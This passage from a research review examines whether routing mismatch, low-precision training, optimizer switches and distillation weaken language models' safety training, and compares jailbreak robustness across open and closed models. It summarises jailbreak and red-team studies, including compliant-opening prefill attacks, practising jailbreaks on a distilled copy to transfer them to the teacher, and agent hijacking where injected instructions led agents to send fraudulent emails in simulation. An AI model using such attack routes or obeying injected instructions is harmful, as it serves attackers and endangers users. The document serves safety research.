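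Unlike Ma and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that training with one update per batch was most stable with the importance ratio alone, capped at 5. They used a similar model but generated the answers in FP8 and trained in BF16, which makes the mismatch larger. Replay reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the scores, and without the ratio, training collapsed quickly even with replay. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short, and their mismatch too mild, to show this.

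Replay may fail to help because it changes what the model is learning. It trains the model to answer well with the recorded experts, but the finished model will use whichever experts its router selects. Zheng and colleagues found that replay is still worthwhile when the developer splits each batch of answers into several updates, because the later updates use increasingly stale answers. Stable training then needed both replay and clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far. Replaying the training program's own earlier choices of expert worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying the generating program's choices worked better with four or eight.

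Router Drift Control, Jin and colleagues' method, leaves the routing alone and drops the answers that it affects most. For each answer, it compares the share of the work that each expert gets in the two programs:

drift = ½ × Σ |share in generation − share in training|

If three experts' shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the drift is 0.1. The method averages the drift over the layers and drops the 8% of answers with the highest drift among those of similar length. It measures drift between two programs, whereas SafeMoE penalises drift between a model before and after fine-tuning.

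Jin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B in asynchronous training, where the model writes answers with older parameters while training continues. The average best score on two mathematics competitions was 57.1% with no correction, 59.9% with capped ratios, 60.9% with replay, and 65.4% with capped ratios and the drift filter. The filter didn't help on logic puzzles.

The 4.5-point lead over replay can't be credited to the filter alone, because Jin and colleagues used capped ratios with the filter but not with replay. In the fairer comparison, with capped ratios alone, the filter added 5.5 points. The filter helped more when the answers were staler. With 16 updates per batch, it raised the score on one of the competitions from 70.6% to 77.0%, but with a single update it lowered that score slightly.

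### Generating answers in low precision

Low-precision generation causes a similar mismatch, even in a dense model with no router. Developers can save money by generating the answers in FP8 or 4 bits, but if the training program uses more precise numbers, it assigns different probabilities to the same tokens. In an MoE model, the rounding also changes which experts are chosen for some tokens, widening the difference.

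Capped ratios can correct for much of this. Dong and colleagues trained the dense Qwen3-8B on school mathematics with NVFP4 arithmetic, FP8 generation and capped ratios, and the result was within 2% of the same training entirely in BF16. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions gave similar results in NVFP4 and BF16.

Another approach is to remove the mismatch at its source, as DeepSeek does by rounding the same way in both programs. Ma and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues' finding that switching from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with more mantissa bits, can also resolve the mismatch. Making the two programs calculate identically doesn't solve staleness, because the model's parameters still change between when it writes an answer and when it learns from it.

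### Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon in pretraining, but many people still fine-tune with AdamW. To test the effect of switching optimizers, Qu and colleagues pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. They then fine-tuned each model on encyclopedia text with each optimizer. The table shows perplexity on encyclopedia text after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before it, so lower is better.

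| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 |

Keeping the same optimizer was better in both cases. The differences were larger when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics. The model solved 61.7% of test problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% after fine-tuning with Muon. It also forgot more with Muon. Its average score on tests of commonsense and science fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon.

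Comparing optimizers at a single step size can be misleading, because larger steps usually make a model both learn more and forget more. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore tried many step sizes and measured how much the model forgot for a given amount of learning. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model with each of two optimizers, then fine-tuned both models on instructions, mathematics and code. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining always gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

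Liu, Wang and Zhang attribute this to a characteristic pattern that each optimizer leaves in the network's activations. When fine-tuning changes a layer's parameters by ΔW, the loss on the original text rises roughly in proportion to the average squared length of ΔWx, where x is the layer's input on that text. If x is (1, 0), changing the first parameter in a row by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, but the same change to the second parameter has no effect. They argue that updates from the optimizer that trained the network fit its activations and so raise the loss less, though their proof relies on several simplifying assumptions.

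LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, reduces the harm from switching optimizers after pretraining. With LoRA, Llama 2-7B scored about 59.6% in mathematics with either Adam or Muon. But when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning may be better. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that for every LoRA result, some step size let ordinary fine-tuning learn at least as much and forget less.

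#### Muon from start to finish

A developer can avoid the mismatch by using Muon throughout, but this may lose some of Muon's advantage. After pretraining, Liu, Wang and Zhang's Muon model had a lower loss than the AdamW model on all three kinds of fine-tuning data (3.20 against 3.51 on mathematics, for example). After fine-tuning, the Muon model's trade-off between learning and forgetting was clearly better on instructions and slightly better on code, but slightly worse on mathematics.

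The researchers suspect that Muon memorises examples before it has fully learned the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens shuffled, which a model can learn only by memorising. The Muon model correctly recalled the next token in 65.0% of the shuffled passages, compared with 55.8% for the AdamW model. On normal passages, the figures were 88.9% for Muon and 90.1% for AdamW. If the same thing happened in safety training, a model might refuse requests like its training examples but fail to refuse the same requests in a new form. The study did not measure refusals or jailbreaks, so this is speculation.

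### Which problems would go unnoticed

A collapse in reinforcement learning is easy to notice because the reward falls and the answers change length. The remedies are also cheap, although researchers disagree about which is best. Safety training that uses reinforcement learning on an MoE model could collapse in the same way, but the developer would probably notice and fix it before release.

A mismatch too small to cause a collapse might do more lasting harm. Some updates would go to experts that didn't produce the harmful answer, leaving those that did partly uncorrected, which is the weakness RASA is meant to fix. If answers to harmful requests tend to have high drift, the drift filter would drop them more often than other answers, and mathematics scores wouldn't reveal the loss. The studies of replay and filtering trained models on mathematics, logic and programming, so they can't show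 whether either problem occurs.

Long pretraining could weaken safety training by leading developers to fine-tune with smaller steps. A developer who sees a model losing its abilities during fine-tuning can reduce the step size, but the model may then learn the new behaviour less thoroughly. If that behaviour is refusal, the model would do better on the usual benchmarks while its safety training became weaker.

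The problems caused by switching optimizers have a simple remedy, but the people who need it may not realize they do. A company that fine-tunes a Muon-pretrained model with AdamW will probably check how well it performs the new task, but not whether it still refuses harmful requests. The experiments also don't show whether refusals fade in the same way as general knowledge, since a model learns to refuse after pretraining, perhaps with a different optimizer.

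Researchers could test the effect of long pretraining without pretraining a new model. They could give the public OLMo-1B checkpoints from 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining the same safety training, choosing the step size separately for each, and measure how often each refuses harmful requests and how often jailbreaks succeed. Fine-tuning both on harmless data and repeating the tests would then show whether the longer-trained model loses its refusals more easily. The same design would work for comparing optimizers, using Qu and colleagues' two 561-million-parameter models.

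## Does a model distilled from another inherit its safety?

A distilled model usually inherits only part of its teacher's safety. The student learns what is in its training examples, so a set of mathematics and programming answers teaches it little about refusing harmful requests and can make it refuse them less often than before. Leaving out safety examples seems to do more harm than distillation itself. In three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adding about a thousand good safety examples cut attack success rates from over 50% to under 7%.

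### How a skill passes on without the refusals

If none of the training prompts is harmful, the training data has no examples of the teacher refusing harmful requests, even if the teacher always refuses them. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the student would explain how to make a bomb.

The training also changes parameters that the student's own refusals depend on. Nearly every answer in a set of mathematics solutions begins by attempting the problem, so training on them may make the student more likely to begin by complying with any request. As with rounding, the loss may not show this change.

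DeepSeek-R1's smaller versions were exposed to both problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1's own training included reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. It used no reinforcement learning on them and documented no safety training for them.

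### R1's students before and after

Li and colleagues compared 32 models, including five distilled from R1 and the models they took to be the starting points for those five. The largest change in attack success rate was in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, under an attack that adds a few sentences to the request to imitate the start of a model's compliant reasoning. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 7.9% for the original to 58.6% for the distilled model.

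In the other four pairs, under the same kind of attack, the students of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B were more robust than the originals, and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were about the same. With one large loss, two gains and two near-ties, the results for this attack don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that distillation for reasoning systematically degrades safety. Their conclusion has more support under a stronger attack, which writes the compliant opening into the model's own reply. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen3-8B's student did better than the original against the weaker attack's added sentences (9.0% compared with 16.1%) but no better against the opening written into the reply (37.3% compared with 36.5%).

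The starting models may explain some of the variation. Meta had given its Llama model safety training, which distillation could damage. Qwen2.5-32B was a pretrained model without instruction training, so it refused few requests to begin with, and training on R1's outputs could teach it to refuse more.

The Llama figure also isn't an exact before-and-after comparison. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release than the Llama it was compared with. Li and colleagues counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and the original Llama writes no separate reasoning. This scoring probably inflates the rise somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 50 points.

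Tests in Chinese showed much smaller losses in safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six models distilled from R1 were 2.2% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, and scored 1.3% and 4.9% lower on two measures of refusal.

### Distillation or just further training?

Any further training can weaken refusals, so a fair test has to compare distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using three small chat models that already had safety training. They trained each model on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using either the reference answers alone or those answers plus the probabilities of a larger model in the same family.

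They also varied the prompt template, the format in which a model receives text. A chat template puts special markers around each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it, while the plain format omits them. All attack success rates in the table are for the chat template.

| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
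| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

In three of the six rows, ordinary fine-tuning damaged safety slightly more than distillation did, so the teacher can't be the cause there. Distillation was clearly worse for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

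The plain format did less harm in every row. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals depend on the chat markers, so training on harmless conversations with the same markers overwrites the refusals. Measurements inside the models fit this idea. Distillation with the plain format left each student's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction). With the chat template, the similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75.

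However, students trained in the plain format learned the task less well, scoring about 24 instead of 29 or 30 on overlap with reference answers. They were also less safe when tested without the markers, which anyone running an open model can remove. Without the markers, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Gemma rose from 17.8% to 34.8%.

Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and student different formats. For Llama on HarmBench, the rate was 39.8% when both used the chat template and 29.8% when both used the plain format, but only 13.4% when the student alone used the chat template and 11.4% when the teacher alone did. They conclude that the student's template matters most. For this model, though, whether the formats match seems to matter more than which one the student gets, because the two mixed settings differ by only 2 points and both matched settings did worse.

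#### An unsafe teacher and harmless data

A student model can inherit a teacher's lack of safety through harmless text. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in two teacher models by subtracting different amounts of each model's refusal direction while it answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set of answers, then tested each copy on 100 harmful requests.

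| Teacher's refusals | Llama-2-7B, teacher and student | Qwen2.5-7B, teacher and student |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% and 2% | 4% and 6% |
| Partly suppressed | 45% and 5% | 59% and 25% |
| Strongly suppressed | 94% and 25% | 83% and 41% |
| Most strongly suppressed | 97% and 33% | 92% and 60% |

They measured the transfer as the rise in the student's attack success rate divided by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen in the last row, this is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61. Llama's figure is 0.32, but 19% of its teacher's outputs were garbled at that setting, so the 0.25 from the row above is more reliable.

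Students of the unaltered teachers stayed safe, even though their training data contained no refusals of harmful requests. Distillation therefore doesn't have to damage safety. But each student learned from an earlier version of itself, which probably changes a model less than learning from a different one. König and colleagues cite evidence that hidden transfer may fail between different base models, so hidden transfer may not explain what happened when R1 was distilled into Llama.

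### When the lessons are refusals

Even fine-tuning a student model on its teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals in languages other than English. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three students on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, including some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

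| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's could have been due to chance. Three larger student models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

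Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that add to each other:

- About a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject or a partly cooperative reply to a role-play. These are safe, but they may teach a student to engage with harmful requests.
- The student may copy and magnify the teacher's occasional failures.
- Training on a narrow task may make the student forget what it knew, including the reasons behind its refusals.

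The last column of the table supports the first cause, since training on short, plain refusals made two of the students safer than they were originally. But those refusals were only 57% of the data, so the students also had less training. Training them on a random sample of the same size would show how much the reduced training mattered.

All three students also got worse at school mathematics, which is evidence of forgetting. Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6%. With simple refusals only, it fell to 61.5% but the model became safer, so a model can forget mathematics without losing its refusals. None of these results isolates the second cause.

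### Restoring refusal with safety examples

The best evidence that missing examples are the main problem comes from experiments that add them. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned R1's students on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreaks and 100 answers to harmless requests. Together, these are about 0.14% as many examples as DeepSeek used for the original distillation. The table shows the average attack success rate over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, with 50 requests of each type.

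| R1 student | No safety examples | R1's usual safe responses | R1's responses with better instructions | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% → 6.7% |
| Llama-8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 2.6% → 5.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% → 7.3% |

The usual responses worked less well because many contained hesitant reasoning. For instance, R1 would reject the harmful core of a request but waver over whether to adopt the persona in the jailbreak prompt. A safety filter didn't catch these examples because nothing in the text was harmful, but like o1-mini's boundary answers, they were bad training data. On Qwen-7B, removing examples with any other fault left the attack success rate at about 45%, while removing the hesitant ones as well cut it to 21%.

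For the better set, the researchers told R1 to refuse immediately and not to consider other ways of helping. An earlier set of instructions, from *RealSafe-R1* (2025), included attention to safety but didn't address the hesitation, and it left the rates at 7–15%. With the better set, average mathematics and programming scores barely changed for the two Qwen models but fell from 47.2% to 41.9% for Llama-8B.

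A student can also write its own safety examples. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave each model harmful prompts, told it that they were harmful and instructed it to refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted and trained the model to give them without the instruction. In Qwen3-1.7B, this cut harmful responses on HarmBench from 52.7% to 28.7% and barely changed the average reasoning score, which went from 64.9% to 64.4%. Training the same model on SafeChain, a set of safe responses from a larger teacher, cut harmful responses only to 47.3% and lowered the reasoning score to 60.9%. Training on STAR-1, another teacher-made set, preserved reasoning slightly better than ThinkSafe but made the model refuse more harmless requests. ThinkSafe also made R1's students safer, so they must have kept some unused ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

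Even when the teacher is very safe, the student's robustness depends on which model writes the training text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining into an ordinary student of the same size. The teacher's robustness carried over best when the student wrote the answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them, which is also how DeepSeek-V4 learns from its specialists. Training on text the teacher wrote could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would.

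### Jailbreaks that carry over to the teacher

Distillation can also create a risk for the teacher, because attackers can practise on the student. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Jailbreaks that worked well on one model were more likely to work on another if the two represented harmless prompts similarly. They measured this similarity by finding each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's representations, then dividing the number of neighbour pairs the models shared by the number found in either model.

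They then used distillation to make models more similar. Three students each learned from a teacher in a different model family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve each student's safety behaviour, they added 5,120 refusals that the student had generated before distillation. Distilling Gemma-2-27B into Qwen2.5-14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher. This was true of a fixed collection of jailbreaks and of GCG strings the researchers found by attacking the student.

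An attacker could do the same to a commercial model by asking it only innocent questions, training a copy on the answers and searching the copy for jailbreaks. The teachers in the experiment were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the attacker's gain against a much larger model could differ. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check a model's outputs, since a developer can update these without retraining the model.

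## Are models that were cheap to train less safe in practice?

Some models that were cheap to train are less safe, but so are some models from the richest developers. Simple attacks break the newest models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and cheap automated searches find attacks that break recent models from Google and xAI. In the largest comparison of open models, the three safest all used mixture-of-experts (MoE), a design that lowers training costs. Robustness seems to depend more on how much work a developer puts into safety than on how much it spends on training, though most of the evidence for this is indirect.

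### Cisco's test of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested several models on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, using an automated search for jailbreaks. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Requests jailbroken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% |
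| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% |

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, having the model evaluate its own reasoning, and distillation.

The sample was small but was enough to show that R1 resisted this attack less well than OpenAI's o1-preview. The attack succeeded in all 50 attempts on R1, so its true success rate is very likely above 93%. But the difference between R1 and Llama is only two requests, which could easily be chance.

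Llama's result is the main problem for Cisco's explanation. Meta, one of the richest developers, trained this dense model with more than eleven times the compute DeepSeek used for V3, the model it turned into R1. Cheap training can't explain why Llama failed, and whatever does explain it could also explain R1's result.

The three methods Cisco named are also unlikely causes. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason, and o1-preview was the most robust model in the table. Distillation produced the smaller models that learned from R1, so it couldn't have weakened R1 itself. Most of the saving in DeepSeek's training came from the mixture of experts in V3, which Cisco didn't mention, rather than from these methods. Cisco also didn't test V3, and comparing it with R1 would have shown whether the reasoning training made the model less safe.

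Soon afterwards, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI found a different weakness in R1 that expensive models shared. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that further training easily removed the safeguards from R1, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

Cisco's later work also suggests caution about ranking models by a single score. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested leading closed models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations. The ranking based on both kinds of test differed from the ranking based on either alone.

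### A ranking of 32 open models

Li and colleagues at Huawei made a much broader comparison, of 32 open models from 13 families. The models had 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and dated from September 2023 to December 2025. The researchers tested them on about 22,000 prompts from five collections, two of which together included 56 jailbreak techniques. A safety classifier judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict.

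The researchers also attacked every model with the imitation reasoning they used on R1's students, placed at the end of the request or at the start of the reply. For each of the five collections of prompts, a model's score was its highest attack success rate with or without the added text. The ranking averages these scores, so it reflects each model's worst case rather than its ordinary behaviour.

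OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three are MoE models that reason before answering. Google's Gemma-3-27B, a dense model, was also in the top five. The three weakest families were Seed-OSS, Mistral-v0.3 and the models distilled from R1, which are all dense.

The ranking doesn't suggest that saving compute makes a model unsafe. Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so training it takes about 18 billion operations per token. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a dense model, takes 216 billion, twelve times as many, but was far less robust. OpenAI stores the experts in both GPT-OSS models in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and post-trained the models with this rounding in place. The safest model in the study was one of these two, so it combined a mixture of experts with 4-bit parameters.

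The ranking also does not show that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design makes a model safer. Li and colleagues caution that its effect "still remains unclear", because the developers used different safety data and training methods and put in different amounts of effort. Several MoE models did badly. Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-4.5-Air, for example, were less safe than the much smaller dense models Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B.

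The two versions of Qwen3-Next provide better evidence about the cause. Alibaba trained both from the same pretrained model, one to answer directly and the other to reason first, so they share an architecture. The reasoning version was among the three safest models, while the direct version ranked below several dense models. Post-training must account for the difference, either through what the model learned about safety or through reasoning before it answers.

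Size had no consistent effect either. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families. Pal found that larger Qwen2.5 models were safer, but used different attacks.

Some developers' models quickly became safer. The Ministral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of a Mistral model from September 2023, and Alibaba's newer models were also safer than its older ones. But newer models weren't always safer. Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's own openPangu, all from 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year old.

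### What users can control

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models through the developers' own services. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, first with plain requests and then when they also supplied a compliant opening for the model's reply.

| Model | Plain request | With supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, completion feature | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat feature | 1.7% | 59.6% |
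| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first two rows are for the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, which users can reach through an ordinary chat or a text-completion feature. It answered plain harmful requests over 20 times as often through the text-completion feature. Its training was the same in both tests, so a developer's choice of features can affect safety more than anything the developer did to save compute.

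With a supplied opening, both Gemini models did worse than DeepSeek's model did in chat. Google's much greater resources didn't prevent this weakness.

The comparison isn't equally fair to every model. DeepSeek and Anthropic let software developers write the start of a model's reply, so the attack worked as intended on their models. For the others, the researchers sent a message in the same form, which some services may not have treated as the start of the reply. This could partly explain GPT-5.2's low rate, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5's, because Anthropic's service allowed the attack.

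### Newer models under attack

In 2026, FAR.AI tested two newer models that refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported on one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken.

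One of the three was a public jailbreak for DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Pro's predecessor, and it worked without changes. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own service, so any extra protection in that service failed too.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, gave a similar result. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one simple jailbreak that reused the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

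According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot AI said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This could limit the harm from a jailbreak, because a jailbroken model can't provide a skill it lacks. But it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse, and FAR.AI's attack also worked on cyber requests.

#### Four closed models

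If low training budgets were the main cause of these failures, models from the richest companies should have resisted attacks well. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four such models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber threats.

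| Model | Developer | Universal attacks, random | Universal attacks, expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

The last column estimates what an attacker would spend using the researchers' software. For the two strongest models it is a statistical lower limit, because the researchers found no universal attack against them. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so these two models could still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker.

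All four developers have far more money than DeepSeek, but the cost of breaking their models varied by a factor of more than 200, so a large budget evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The test included no cheaply trained model and used different attacks from the tests of DeepSeek and Kimi, so it can't show whether V4-Pro is weaker than Grok 4.5.

The results for older versions suggest that safeguards reflect a developer's priorities. Ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal for biological threats against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had already withstood every attack in the test.

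### Government tests and what they compared

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak made DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, respond to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

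CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading US models. The hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software in a simulation. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

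These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they could have several causes besides training. The US models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which users reach only through their developers' services, and those services can check requests and answers with separate filters. If an attack gets a harmful answer from a model 40% of the time and a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, the user receives a harmful answer only 4% of the time, although the model itself is no more robust.

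CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a later comparison in which only some of the models had such filters. For the safety tests, CAISI left the developers' filters on for the Claude models and GPT-5.5, but ran the Chinese open models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any, as someone who downloaded them might. This is a sensible way to measure the danger each product poses, but it can't show whether one model learned to refuse better than another.

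GLM-5.2 still did fairly well without filters. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It resisted an automated search for new hijacking attacks longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed US models. CAISI ran it in FP8, so it refused these requests even with 8-bit rounding.

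However, its safeguards had clear gaps. It answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and it never refused in ten tests that asked for help developing software exploits. The exploit tasks weren't openly malicious, which may explain why the model didn't refuse them.

Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic spent about that much on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to attack than other Chinese open models, which suggests that a small budget doesn't always mean weak safeguards.

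The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. The institutes switched off the filters on the closed US models because they wanted to measure ability, so the results show that K3's safeguards were weak, but not that they were weaker than other models'.

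#### Open parameters

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all publish their models' parameters, which weakens the models' safeguards regardless of what training cost. Anyone can download the model, run it without filters and train it to stop refusing. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of very expensive models whose parameters are published, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

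In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) estimated that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Many well-known cheap models are open and many expensive ones are closed, so a simple comparison of cheap and expensive models would partly measure the difference between open and closed models.

### Could low cost weaken safety indirectly?

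A developer with little money might train a sound model and then do too little to protect it. Safety training uses little compute, but the developer also has to pay experts to look for jailbreaks, build filters and monitor conversations. Filters add a cost to every conversation, which is a particular problem for a company that competes on price, as DeepSeek does. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4-Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

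This kind of work probably matters. Davies reports that finding a jailbreak for a single model took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Extra work on biological risks can explain that gap, but training cost can't, because both times are for the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* also reports that jailbreaking different companies' latest models takes from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

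*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) credits the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test to more than a year of steady investment. Developers in a hurry may not spend that long. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after releasing K3, but that short gap doesn't show that it neglected its safeguards, because a company can keep improving them from one release to the next.

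The old jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro is the clearest sign of neglect. DeepSeek could have found this weakness by searching social media for jailbreaks and testing them. Fixing it should have been affordable, since Zhang, Loye and colleagues made models distilled from R1 much more robust with only about 1,100 training examples. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the failure. DeepSeek may have given the problem a low priority, as Google and xAI may have done with weaknesses in their own models.

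None of these studies measured what developers spent on safety. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in robustness between model families may indicate different levels of investment in safety, but they infer that investment from the robustness it is supposed to explain. To test the argument, researchers would need records of each developer's spending and staff time on safety, separate from its training budget. They could then check whether developers that spend less on training also spend less on safety, and whether their models are easier to attack as a result.

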